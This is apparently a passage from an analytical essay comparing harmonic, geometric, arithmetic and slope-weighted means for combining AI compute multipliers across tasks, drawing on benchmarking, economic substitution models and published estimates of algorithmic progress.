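Computer engineers have used the same arithmetic to attack the geometric mean. *How not to lie with statistics* had recommended it because its rankings do not depend on the reference machine. Smith took an example from that paper, in which three processors run two programs with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and calculated both means:

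| Processor | Program 1 | Program 2 | Weighted arithmetic mean time | Weighted geometric mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 40 | 28 | 26.4 |
| Y | 10 | 80 | 38 | 23.0 |
| Z | 40 | 20 | 32 | 30.3 |

Processor Y takes the longest to finish the workload, yet it ranks first by geometric mean. If these times were the compute used by three AI methods, the method that used the most compute would get the best score.

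*Choosing the Right Mean* works out what workload would make the geometric mean correct for two computers from Smith's earlier example. The computers take 1,001 and 110 seconds to run the same two programs but have the same geometric mean. Their total running times would be equal only if users ran the first program 100 times as often as the second. With three or more computers, generally no workload matches all of the geometric means.

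Likewise, the geometric mean of two tasks' compute multipliers equals the factor by which total compute falls only if the second task's share of the old compute was √(m₂/m₁) times the first's. With multipliers of 2 and 100, mathematics would have had to take 88% of the old compute instead of 10%. With multipliers of 2 and 8, the more improved task would have needed two thirds. The workload for which the geometric mean gives the total saving therefore depends on the method.

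Lizy John, who later studied SPEC's outliers with Iqbal, extended Smith's argument. In *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance*, she considers five programs that take 500, 50, 200, 1,000 and 250 seconds on an old machine and 250, 50, 50, 1,250 and 200 seconds on a new one. The speedups are 2, 1, 4, 0.8 and 1.25. The overall speedup depends on how people use the machine:

| Workload | Correct mean of the speedups | Overall speedup |
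|---|---|---|
| Each program once | Harmonic, weighted by old times | 1.11 |
| Equal time on each program on the old machine | Unweighted harmonic | 1.32 |
| Equal time on each program on the new machine | Unweighted arithmetic | 1.81 |

The geometric mean, 1.52, matches none of these. John thinks it makes sense only when the quantities multiply, like the gains of successive stages in an amplifier. Since running times add, she concludes that a geometric mean across a benchmark suite is not meaningful.

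In a 2024 paper whose title begins "R.I.P. geomean speedup", Lieven Eeckhout renewed the criticism of the geometric mean and recommended harmonic mean speedups, in an "equal-time" or an "equal-work" version. If all programs take equal time on the old machine, the overall speedup is the unweighted harmonic mean. If all programs do an equal amount of work, slow programs take up more of the old machine's time and get more weight.

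Nematallah replies that Eeckhout implicitly assumes that users run the programs back to back, so that only the total time matters. A suite's designers may not intend that. The SPEC program perlbench is not 4.5 times as important as x264 just because it takes 503 seconds on one server and x264 takes 113. Nematallah recommends the geometric mean if equal percentage gains are equally valuable on every program, and the harmonic or arithmetic mean if equal absolute gains are. Mashey had argued that speedups are lognormal, but Nematallah considers this irrelevant because a benchmark score is meant to compare machines, not to estimate a typical speedup.

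Benchmarks for AI coding agents use different means. *GSO* (2025), which tests whether agents can make existing software faster, uses the harmonic mean. It gives the example of speedups of 0.1 and 1,000, whose geometric mean of 10 hides that one test now runs ten times more slowly. Their harmonic mean is 0.2.

The harmonic mean can also hide a slowdown. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) gives the example of speedups of 0.75 and 1,000, which have a harmonic mean of 1.5. A benchmark that forbids slowdowns therefore needs a separate rule against them. Switching from total time to an unweighted harmonic mean made little difference in Accelerate Bench. Of 175 submissions with a total speedup of at least 1.25, only four had a harmonic mean below 1.25.

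*Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of AI-written bug fixes, uses the geometric mean because the study has no natural baseline. The human-written fix is only one of several solutions and may not be the fastest, so the score should not depend on which solution goes in the denominator.

Smith and John are right that the geometric mean does not measure total time, and Nematallah does not dispute this. When the workload is known, anyone can calculate the total. When it is unknown, John accepts an unweighted mean. She would use the arithmetic mean of the speedups if each program runs for an equal part of the day on the new machine, and allows the harmonic mean for someone who considers the suite's own running times meaningless. Both choices are guesses that users divide their time equally among programs, on the new machine for the arithmetic mean and on the old one for the harmonic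 mean. Nematallah instead judges that equal percentage gains are equally valuable, but he offers no evidence that users value them equally. Economists can turn that judgment into a claim about behaviour by asking how users respond when the compute needed for some tasks falls much more than for others.

### When users shift between tasks

So far we have assumed that the company does the same work before and after the change. But if mathematics needs 100 times less compute, users may ask for much more of it. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures this response. When the compute needed per unit of one task falls by 1% relative to another, users do about s% more of that task relative to the other.

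In the standard economic model, a user who does an amount xᵢ of each task gets a total value of

V = (Σ aᵢ·xᵢ^((s−1)/s))^(s/(s−1))

where aᵢ is a fixed number that reflects how much the user cares about task i. Let pᵢ be the compute needed per unit of the task. We can find the average multiplier in four steps:

1. A user with a fixed compute budget gets the most value when the last operation spent on each task adds the same amount. An extra unit of task i adds value in proportion to aᵢ·xᵢ^(−1/s), so this must be proportional to pᵢ. Solving for xᵢ gives xᵢ = K·(aᵢ/pᵢ)^s, where K is the same for every task.
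2. The compute spent on task i is pᵢxᵢ = K·aᵢ^s·pᵢ^(1−s). If P is the sum of aᵢ^s·pᵢ^(1−s) over all tasks, total spending is K·P, and each task's share wᵢ is its own term divided by P.
3. Putting xᵢ into the formula for V gives K·P^(s/(s−1)). Dividing by the spending, K·P, shows that each unit of compute yields a value of P^(1/(s−1)).
4. The new method lowers pᵢ to pᵢ/mᵢ, which multiplies task i's term in P by mᵢ^(s−1). P therefore grows by a factor of Σwᵢmᵢ^(s−1), and the value per unit of compute grows by a factor of

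M = (Σ wᵢ·mᵢ^(s−1))^(1/(s−1))

M is also the factor by which the user could cut the compute budget without being worse off. At s = 0 the exponents are −1 and M is the harmonic mean, so the total compute calculation is a special case of this formula. At s = 2 the exponents are 1 and M is the arithmetic mean.

The formula divides by zero at s = 1, but it approaches the geometric mean as s approaches 1. When s is close to 1, mᵢ^(s−1) is approximately 1 + (s−1)·ln mᵢ, so the logarithm of the sum is approximately (s−1)·Σwᵢ·ln mᵢ. Dividing by s−1 leaves Σwᵢ·ln mᵢ, the logarithm of the geometric mean.

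For the example with translation and mathematics, a user who keeps the budget at 100 units would respond as follows:

| s | Mean | Mathematics' share of new compute | Translation done (before = 1) | Mathematics done (before = 1) | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harmonic | 0.2% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | In between | 1.5% | 2.2 | 15 | 2.4 |
| 1 | Geometric | 10% | 2 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | In between | 44% | 1.2 | 440 | 5.2 |
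| 2 | Arithmetic | 85% | 0.34 | 847 | 11.8 |

As s rises further, M approaches 100, the largest multiplier, because the user gives up translation almost entirely.

The middle columns make it easier to judge whether an elasticity is realistic. The arithmetic mean implies that this user would give up two thirds of the translation to do 847 times as much mathematics. A translation agency would not do that, but a research group that used translation only to read the occasional foreign paper might. The geometric mean implies that users keep using 10% of their compute for mathematics however efficient it becomes. So Nematallah's assumption that equal percentage gains are equally valuable holds if users always divide their compute equally between the tasks.

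Diewert's paper on price indices uses the same family of means, with prices in place of multipliers, and distinguishes strong from weak substitutes. When one brand of frozen juice goes on sale, its share of spending on juice will probably rise, which means s is above 1. A discount on a broad category typically raises its sales but not its share of spending, so s between broad categories is at most about 1. By analogy, s is probably high between two AI tools that do the same job and low between translation and mathematics.

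### Weights from before and after the change

Economists who study how AI affects work face the same choice of weights. In the draft *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, asks how much more people produce if a language model speeds up some of their tasks. The mathematics is the same, with hours of work in place of compute.

He calculates the gain for a fivefold speedup on tasks that take up 10% of a person's time. The answer depends on whether the 10% was measured before or after the person started using the model:

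| s | Gain if the share was 10% before | Gain if the share was 10% after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

The two columns differ because the speedup changes how people spend their time. A task's share of time goes from w before the change to v after it, where v is proportional to w·m^(s−1). If s is below 1, the faster tasks take up a smaller share than before, so a 10% share after the change was a larger share before it. If s is above 1, it was a smaller share.

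Rewriting the formula in terms of the new shares gives M = (Σ vᵢ·mᵢ^(1−s))^(1/(1−s)). The arithmetic mean is therefore correct at s = 0 and the harmonic mean at s = 2, the reverse of the result for old shares. The same mean works for both only at s = 1, where the shares do not change.

Cunningham's own use of ChatGPT shows how large the disagreement can be. He imagines spending 5 minutes of an 8-hour day on literature reviews that would have taken him 8 hours to do unaided, a speedup of 96. It looks as if he does 16 hours of work in 8. Applying the formula to the 5 minutes, which are a share after the change, gives:

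- s = 0: he would have spent about half of his day on literature reviews anyway, and his output has almost doubled.
- s = 1: he would have spent 5 minutes a day on them anyway, and his output has risen by 4.9%.
- s = 2: he would have spent about 3 seconds a day on them, and his output has risen by 1%.

The measured speedup is the same in each case, so even measuring it perfectly would leave the overall gain uncertain by a factor of almost 100.

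Cunningham also criticises a 2025 estimate by Anthropic. As he summarises it, people use its Claude model for about 25% of their tasks, each of which takes 80% less time, which saves about 20% in total. He argues that this requires constant time shares, or s = 1. But 20% is the exact saving at s = 0, because 100 hours of the same work become 75 + 5 = 80 hours. With constant shares, M would be 5^0.25, or about 1.5, and people could match their old output in a third less time. He is still right that the estimate depends on an assumption about substitution. If the 25% is instead a share of time after people started using Claude, and s is 0, their output has doubled.

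The formula also assumes the same elasticity at every price, which Cunningham considers risky for large speedups. He compares a large speedup to inventing a way to turn lead into gold. A small fall in the price of gold would hardly change how people use it, but if gold became cheap enough, they would make all sorts of things from it. For large changes, he would rather measure how the time spent on a task changes at each level of efficiency.

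The formula also gives zero value to tasks that nobody did before, because their old share is zero, and zero times any finite multiplier is zero, however much people use the new ability. Cunningham suspects that language models mostly make such tasks practical. He compares this to cutting the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota while leaving other car prices alone. People who could afford only a Toyota are better off, but by much less than if all cars had become cheaper. In his notes, he concludes that the elasticity of substitution is not useful for this problem.

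### Evidence on the elasticity

Cunningham guesses, based on his own experience rather than measurements, that language models mostly speed up tasks that people would not otherwise spend time on, such as fact-checking and making charts. If so, s would be above 1.

An article by Epoch AI has data on a different elasticity, the one between AI and everything else that people and companies buy. If this elasticity is above 1, cheaper AI raises the share of spending that goes to AI. According to the article, spending on AI compute has risen more than 1,000-fold over the deep learning era, even as better methods lowered the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Epoch AI concludes that better methods increase spending on compute.

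This is weak evidence for the size of the elasticity, and the article doesn't give an estimate. It acknowledges that better methods also make larger training runs more attractive, because they raise the performance developers expect from a given amount of compute. Spending can therefore rise even if users don't shift between products. Investors may also be paying for products they expect in the future. Even a precise estimate would describe how money moves from other goods to AI, but averaging multipliers requires knowing how compute moves between AI tasks.

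The history of ordinary computers suggests that an elasticity can change. The cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computing infrastructure grew from a negligible share of US output in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then its share declined. The article puts spending on all computing hardware at about 0.6% today. Epoch AI infers that the elasticity was above 1 at first and has since fallen below it, possibly because the market became saturated. Someone who already has a mobile phone, for instance, has little use for a second. If AI tasks follow the same pattern, the right mean for a task's users could move from the arithmetic end of the range towards the harmonic end as they run out of uses for more of it.

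A company could estimate the elasticity between its own tasks from usage records because, as Cunningham points out, it can be calculated from the shares before and after a change. For two tasks, the ratio of their shares changes by a factor of (m₂/m₁)^(s−1). Suppose mathematics rises from 10% of compute to 20% in the example above. Its ratio to translation goes from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, while the ratio of the multipliers is 50. The elasticity s is then 1 + ln 2.25 / ln 50, or about 1.2, and M is 3.5.

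This works only if the new method caused the shift. If the company gained a university as a customer in the same month, mathematics would have grown anyway. Cunningham suggests experiments that avoid this problem, such as asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, or adding an artificial delay to each request and watching which tasks they drop.

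## One training run that serves every skill

The compute-bill calculation does not work for training a general model. A single run teaches every skill, so there are no compute shares to use as weights.

With the earlier multipliers of 2 for translation and 100 for mathematics, total compute would fall from 100 units to 45.1 if each task had its own model. But if one run of 100 units teaches both skills, a run of 45.1 units with the new method would match an old run of 4,510 units in mathematics and only 90.2 units in translation. The company cannot turn its surplus in mathematics into better translation, so it needs 50 units to keep the quality of translation.

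### The largest and smallest multipliers

Assume for now that each multiplier is the same at every scale. A new run with compute C then matches an old run with compute mᵢC on skill i, which gives exact answers to two questions:

- How much compute would the old method need to match the new model on every skill? It needs at least mᵢC for each skill, so it needs C times the largest multiplier.
- How far can a developer cut compute with the new method without losing anything on any skill? A new run with compute C/k matches an old run with compute mᵢC/k. No skill gets worse only if k is at most mᵢ for every skill, so k can be no larger than the smallest multiplier.

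With multipliers of 2 and 8, the old method would need 8 times the compute to match the new one on both skills, but the developer can only halve compute without getting worse at either. Every mean lies between 2 and 8. The harmonic mean, 3.2, gives the right saving when each task has its own compute, but it overstates the saving here.

Each limit is fragile because it depends on a single skill. For Minerva with majority voting, the limits are 6 and 1,200,000. One benchmark with no gain lowers the smallest multiplier to 1, so by this standard OpenAI could not have saved any compute by using InstructGPT's methods. Adding benchmarks to a suite can move the limits further apart but not closer together.

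A developer who has promised customers that nothing will get worse needs the smallest multiplier. A regulator worried about dangerous skills needs the largest multiplier among those skills, because on one of them a new run could match an old run that used that many times as much compute.

If multipliers vary with scale, the two questions have different answers even for a single skill. For example, the Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM at 10¹⁶ FLOP is about 15 for the first question and about 7 for the second.

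### Weighing one skill against another

Most developers would accept a slightly worse translator in return for a much better mathematician. To find the multiplier for them, we need to know how they value the skills. Let vᵢ be the value of one more point on skill i, and bᵢ the skill's scaling slope. Suppose the total value of a model is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its v. The average multiplier M follows in three steps, with logarithms to base 10:

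1. At the same compute, the new method raises the score on skill i by bᵢ·log mᵢ, so it raises the total value by Σvᵢbᵢ·log mᵢ.
2. Giving the old method M times the compute raises the score on skill i by bᵢ·log M, so it raises the total value by log M × Σvᵢbᵢ.
3. Setting the two equal gives

log M = Σvᵢbᵢ·log mᵢ / Σvᵢbᵢ

This is a geometric mean in which each skill's weight is proportional to v·b. Since bᵢ·log mᵢ is simply the gain in points, gᵢ, the formula is also

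log M = Σvᵢgᵢ / Σvᵢbᵢ

The numerator is the value the method adds, and the denominator is the value a tenfold increase in compute would add. C does not appear in the formula, so M is also the factor by which a developer could cut compute and keep the same total value.

Here is an example in which a point is worth the same on every skill:

| Skill | Scaling slope | Gain in points | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
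| Puzzles | 2 | 7.2 | 3,980 |
| Coding | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Translation | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The gains add up to 10.2 points and the slopes to 22, so M is 10^(10.2/22), or 2.9. The unweighted means are 1,330 (arithmetic), 20 (geometric) and 2.0 (harmonic). We can check each of them by asking how many points the old method would gain from that much extra compute:

| Compute given to the old method | Puzzles | Coding | Translation | Total |
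|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times (harmonic) | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| 2.9 times (slope-weighted) | 0.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 10.2 |
| 20 times (geometric) | 2.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 28.6 |
| 1,330 times (arithmetic) | 6.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 68.7 |
| 3,980 times (largest multiplier) | 7.2 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 79.2 |

Only the slope-weighted mean gives the new method's total of 10.2. A developer who relied on the geometric mean would think the new method was equivalent to 20 times the compute, but that much compute would bring almost three times as many points as the new method does.

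The plain geometric mean is right for every set of multipliers only if v·b is the same for every skill. In this example, a point on puzzles would have to be worth five points on coding. Someone might believe that, but using the geometric mean builds in that ratio only because extra compute raises puzzle scores just a little.

Changing the units of a score does not affect M. If a benchmark reports fractions instead of percentages, its slope becomes 100 times smaller, but each point becomes worth 100 times as much. M also passes the time reversal and chaining tests as long as v and b stay fixed. If a new method makes a scaling curve steeper, both the multipliers and the weights depend on scale, and M has to be computed from the curves.

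### When extra compute barely helps

The slope-weighted mean largely solves the problem of huge multipliers on tasks where extra compute does little, because the slope that inflates the multiplier also reduces the task's weight. Here is the same example with the gain on puzzles fixed at 7.2 points and a slope that falls to zero:

| Slope on puzzles | Multiplier on puzzles | Geometric mean | Slope-weighted mean |
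|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,980 | 20 | 2.91 |
| 1 | 16 million | 316 | 3.06 |
| 0.5 | 250 trillion | 79,000 | 3.14 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 3.24 |

In the last row, puzzles add nothing to the denominator but still add 7.2 points to the numerator. The harmonic mean also stays finite, at 2.0, but only because it gives puzzles almost no weight. If the gain on puzzles doubled to 14.4 points with a slope of 2, the harmonic mean would still be 2.0, while the slope-weighted mean would rise from 2.9 to 6.2.

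The slope-weighted mean also needs less extrapolation. The multiplier of 3,980 describes an old model with 3.6 orders of magnitude more compute, which may never have been trained, whereas a multiplier of 2.9 is less than half an order of magnitude away. Extrapolating far is a problem because it is unclear what counts as the old method at a much larger scale. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, ask whether developers may only add chips or may also adjust the training process. If they may only add chips, the multiplier probably becomes very high very quickly.

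### Two published cases

Lifland and colleagues list gains and baseline scores for several techniques, enough to calculate a slope-weighted mean. For majority voting, they compare Google's LaMDA and PaLM, which differ sevenfold in training compute. On five mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, majority voting added 4 to 14.4 points, while the larger model outscored the smaller by 20 to 39.9 points.

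The other case is LATS, a program that has a language model try several courses of action, test the results and search for the best one. LATS raised GPT-3.5's score on the HumanEval coding test from 48.1% to 86.9%. GPT-4, with perhaps ten times the training compute, averaged 79% without LATS. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that require combining several facts, Davidson and colleagues report that LATS scored 39 points higher than an earlier program of the same kind, and that GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points.

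So LATS gained 39 points on both tests, but the multiplier is about 400 on HotpotQA and 18 on HumanEval, because compute helps twice as much with coding. With equal value per point, the means are:

| Technique | Harmonic | Geometric | Arithmetic | Slope-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting (five benchmarks) | 1.67 | 1.69 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| LATS (two benchmarks) | 34 | 85 | 208 | 50 |

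The choice of mean matters for LATS but hardly at all for majority voting. The LATS slopes are uncertain, however. Four published results for GPT-4 on HumanEval range from 67% to 87%, and the slope-weighted mean is 197 with the lowest and 28 with the highest. A slope estimated from only two models can therefore cause as large an error as the wrong mean.

### Scores with a ceiling

The straight-line calculation for LATS also gives the old method an impossible HumanEval score of 100.5% with 50 times the compute. Real scores level off before they reach 100%, so Lifland and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the HumanEval results of models from GPT-Neo to GPT-4. The curve's slope is about 29 points per tenfold increase in compute at a score of 50%, 10 points at 90%, and 1 point at 99%. Going from 50% to 60% takes 2.2 times the compute, but going from 89% to 99% takes about 140 times.

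When the curves bend, M has no simple formula, but we can still find it from its definition, as the amount of compute at which the old method's total value equals the new method's. For LATS, if the old method's HumanEval score follows a curve of that steepness from 48.1% while its HotpotQA score still follows a straight line, M rises from 50 to about 170. M was lower before because straight lines overstated the benefit of extra compute, which made LATS look worse by comparison.

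If the old method's score on a task levels off below the new method's, that task has no multiplier of its own, but M can still exist. Suppose the old method has levelled off at 90% on one task, where the new method scores 95%. On another task, the new method scores 3 points higher, and the old method gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The old method can then match the new method's total score by gaining 8 points on the second task, which takes 10^(8/10), or about 6.3, times the compute.

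A single target score cannot make up for a ceiling in this way, so the choice of target matters a lot. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that newer methods needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Better methods look less important when the target is easy, because extra compute soon brings old methods up to it. If the target is hard, better methods seem to explain almost all of the progress, because old methods might need arbitrary amounts of compute to reach it.

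*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) adds that Transformer-based image-recognition models might need more compute than older models to reach the same score. Such a method could have a multiplier below 1 at an easy target and an infinite multiplier at a hard one.

### Scores that fall with compute

Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) explains that on TruthfulQA, for example, larger models are more likely to choose popular misconceptions over facts.

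When scores fall as models grow, which is called inverse scaling, a small improved model beating a larger one doesn't give a reliable lower bound. The small model would score higher even without the improvement, so a method that does nothing can appear to have a large multiplier. This casts doubt on InstructGPT's multiplier on TruthfulQA, and on the one above 220 that Davidson and colleagues report for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that can search the web. The methods may have helped a lot, but these bounds don't show how much.

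Lifland and colleagues point out that inverse scaling could make a multiplier infinite, since adding compute never closes the gap. But if the slope on puzzles is −2 instead of 2, the formula converts a gain of 7.2 points into a multiplier of 10^(7.2/−2), or 1/3,980. Taken literally, this is correct, because a much smaller old model would do equally well on puzzles. But that model would be far worse at everything else, and averaging 1/3,980 with the other multipliers makes a helpful method look harmful.

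The slope-weighted calculation still works. The gains still add up to 10.2 points, the slopes now add up to 18, and M is 3.7. M was 3.2 when the slope for puzzles was zero. It is higher now because extra compute lowers the old method's score on puzzles, and the old method has to make up those points on the other skills. Because puzzles have a negative weight, M is larger than all three multipliers in the formula (1/3,980, 2 and 1) and is no longer strictly a mean. The developer can still use it to work out how much compute the old method would need.

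A noisy slope also does less harm in a slope-weighted mean. The downward slope behind the multiplier of 0.05 for chain-of-thought prompting would have slightly reduced the denominator, and the gain on that task would have counted in full.

The formula fails when Σvb is zero or negative, meaning that extra compute does not raise the total value. No amount of compute then makes the old method as valuable as an improved one. This can happen for someone who cares only about a few tasks with inverse scaling.

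Inverse scaling may also be temporary. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, identified eleven, using models of up to 280 billion parameters. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested these tasks on PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much compute. As the models grew, scores fell and then rose on six tasks, and rose on another. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that on three of the tasks counted as U-shaped, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. It also predicts that models will keep getting worse with scale at resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads.

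On a U-shaped curve, a tiny gain in score can produce a very large multiplier. Suppose the old method scores 60% at first, drops to 40% with 100 times the compute, and returns to 60% with 10,000 times. A new method that scores 60.1% at the starting compute has a multiplier of just over 10,000, because the old method needs that much more compute to match it.

### Skills the old method lacks

Some improvements let a model do things it could not do before. Davidson and colleagues give the examples of synthesising chemicals and playing Minecraft, which a language model can do only with a program that carries out its commands. They consider the multiplier meaningless in such cases, and suggest comparing two such programs with each other or using tests like HumanEval, which a model can also attempt without such a program. Lifland and colleagues use internet access as their example. They think a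 GPT-6 without it would probably struggle to beat GPT-4 with it on tasks that require acting online.

A slope-weighted mean can include a skill that the old method can't improve with more compute, but the result may not make sense. Suppose a new method raises a model's score for using the internet from 0% to 60%, while the old method would stay at 0% with any amount of compute. The new method also adds 3 points on coding and none on translation, and each of those two skills has a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. M is then 10^(63/20), or about 1,400. To match the total gain of 63 points, the old method would have to gain 31.5 points each on coding and translation. If it already scores 80% on both, it can gain at most 40 points in total, so no amount of compute is enough.

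Adding up scores also lets better translation make up for having no internet access, which doesn't suit a user who wants a model to book a flight. For that user, the relevant number is the largest multiplier, which is infinite.

### Should raw performance replace multipliers?

Lifland and colleagues tentatively recommend that researchers focus mostly on raw performance, especially over long periods, because multipliers are hard to interpret and can be misleading. They see a very high multiplier as slight evidence that a method works well, but as substantial evidence that extra compute has stopped helping. They wanted to estimate how dangerous a model could become as people improve it after release, and they think it is better to do that by measuring performance directly on tests of dangerous capabilities.

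Davidson and colleagues converted points into compute because benchmarks have no common unit. The conversion is reasonable if extra compute does little to raise the score on a task because the task is hard. But scores may also rise slowly because the task has little to do with what larger models learn, or because the largest models already score close to 100%. In those cases, the multiplier exaggerates the method's importance.

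Raw scores do not solve this problem either. Adding up points on several benchmarks requires deciding what a point on each is worth, and near a ceiling one more point can mean half as many mistakes. The slope-weighted formula uses the same values v and gains g, then divides by Σvb to express the result as compute. An analyst who distrusts the slopes can stop at Σvg, but comparing a method with buying more chips, or calculating effective compute, requires a multiplier.

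*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress as both the fall in training compute needed for a given level of estimated capability and the rise in capability for a given amount of compute. Its direct estimates of the fall in compute range from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold a year. The paper describes this method as quite unreliable because there is so little data.

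Another option is to measure ability in a unit that makes different skills comparable. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses the standard deviation of human performance. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, by 1.2 on the LSAT for law schools, and by 1.0 and 1.4 on the mathematical and verbal parts of the GRE for graduate schools. The slope for the verbal GRE is therefore almost three times the slope for the SAT. A plain geometric mean of multipliers would give a standard deviation on the SAT almost three times the weight of one on the verbal GRE, only because the slopes differ.

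Converting this unit back into compute is still uncertain. The post's best guess is that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations, but it also mentions estimates of 2 to 4, based on a program that learned to play Go. A method that raises ability by one standard deviation has a multiplier of about 7 if a tenfold increase adds 1.2 standard deviations, but only 1.8 if it adds 4.

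## How published estimates of AI progress are averaged

Forecasters usually want one yearly multiplier for all improvements in AI methods, so they have to combine figures from several tasks, capability levels or periods. Few discuss which mean to use. Their estimates differ partly because they use different means, although differences in data often matter more.

### One task standing for the rest

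Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured their 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet over the years 2012 to 2019. They also collected figures for machine translation, the board game Go and the video game Dota. Here are the four, with the yearly rate that each implies:

| Task | Fall in compute | Period | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
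| Image recognition | 44 | 7 years | 1.7 |
| Translation | 61 | 3 years | 3.9 |
| Go | 8 | 1 year | 8 |
| Dota | 5 | 2 months | 15,600 |

The Dota figure comes from a single laboratory that trained its own system a second time. Turning two months into a year raises 5 to the sixth power, which makes a modest gain look enormous. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota rates belong to a different regime from the others, and they do not average the four. If someone did, the result would depend almost entirely on the mean and on Dota:

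| Mean of the yearly factors | All four tasks | Without Dota |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,910 | 4.6 |
| Geometric | 30 | 3.8 |
| Harmonic | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Hernandez and Brown used only image recognition to calculate effective compute. The compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied this by the 25-fold efficiency gain in image recognition up to 2018, because the network behind the 44-fold gain came out a year later. The result is a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They thought 25 was probably too low, since the other domains had improved faster. It also leaves out AlexNet's own gain over earlier methods, and they suggest that new capabilities of this kind might be equivalent to a gain of 100-fold or more.

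Averaging the 25 with the 61 for translation would have raised the estimate to between 10.6 million (harmonic) and 12.9 million (arithmetic). The choice of tasks therefore mattered more here than the choice of mean. Even the single-task figure depended on a judgment about when to stop training. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the 44 would have been 30.

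Hernandez and Brown also cite an estimate from outside AI that does combine many tasks. The head of Gurobi, which sells software for solving optimization problems, ran successive versions of such software on 1,892 problems and added up the solving times. The total halved every 13 months over 21 years. Dividing an old version's total by a new version's gives the harmonic mean of the speedups weighted by the old times, so the problems that took the old version longest count most. The test stopped any problem after 30,000 seconds and recorded that as its time, which understated the older versions' solving times and made progress look slower than it was.

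### Judged averages and discounted stacking

Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate the combined gain from techniques that developers apply after training, such as tools, prompting and fine-tuning. They counted a technique only if it cost at most 10% as much as the original training and made the model at most 100 times as expensive to run. They first judged what each technique is worth on an "average task", then combined the techniques within each of five categories, and finally combined the categories.

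For the first step they used what they call "a hacky sort of logarithmic average, like biasing toward lower ones", and wondered in the same footnote whether it was principled. They considered five groups of tasks (question answering, common-sense reasoning, mathematics, coding, and collections of many benchmarks), and their one stated rule was that a gain on only one group counted for a fifth of its size. They estimated that WebGPT gave a gain of about 20 on question answering and helped a little elsewhere, so they gave it 20 × 2/5 = 8.

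This rule is an arithmetic mean, and it gives a task with no gain a multiplier of 0 instead of 1. For other techniques they took a low value. The table compares their choices with the three means. ReAct is a program that lets a model alternate between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion is one that lets a model learn from its failed attempts.

| Technique | Multipliers | Their value | Harmonic | Geometric | Arithmetic |
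|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 20 on two groups, 1 on three | 8 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 8.6 |
| Chain of thought | 1.5 and 9 | 3 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| ReAct | 2 and 4 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Reflexion | 5 and 86 | 5 | 9.5 | 21 | 46 |
| LATS | 20 and 400 | 20 | 38 | 89 | 210 |

No single mean reproduces all the values in their column. For each of the last three techniques, the value is the smaller multiplier, and for WebGPT it is close to the arithmetic mean. They put InstructGPT at 30 because it seemed "roughly fair".

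In the second step, each new technique received an exponent between 0 and 1 for how well it adds to the earlier ones in its category. Toolformer has a multiplier of about 7, but its exponent is 0.3 because it overlaps with WebGPT. It therefore raises the category's total by a factor of 7^0.3, or 1.8, from 9 to 16. An exponent of 0.3 means that the technique keeps 30% of its orders of magnitude.

By October 2023 the category totals were 169 for better data (which includes InstructGPT), 161 for choosing among several solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for programs such as LATS, and 16 for tools. The total for data is doubtful because it jumps from 30 to 134 in a row whose technique has an exponent of 0 and so should not change the total. This suggests that the table omits a technique.

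The third step sorts the categories from largest to smallest and discounts each one more heavily than the last:

Total = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

They set M to 0.6 and also tried other values. Putting the category totals into the formula gives the second column below. The trends are their own, fitted to the totals at successive dates:

| M | Total multiplier, October 2023 | Trend (orders of magnitude a year) | Factor per year |
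|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 45,000 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 1.6 | 40 |

Without any discount, the total would be about 860 million.

The choice of discount affects the total far more than the choice of mean. Suppose we replace the 30 for InstructGPT with each mean in turn of the first set of ten assumed tasks from earlier, and scale the data category in proportion. With M at 0.6, the total becomes 15,000 for the harmonic mean, 23,000 for the geometric and 650,000 for the arithmetic. The choice of mean therefore changes the total by up to 43 times, while the values of M in the table change it by up to 2,000 times.

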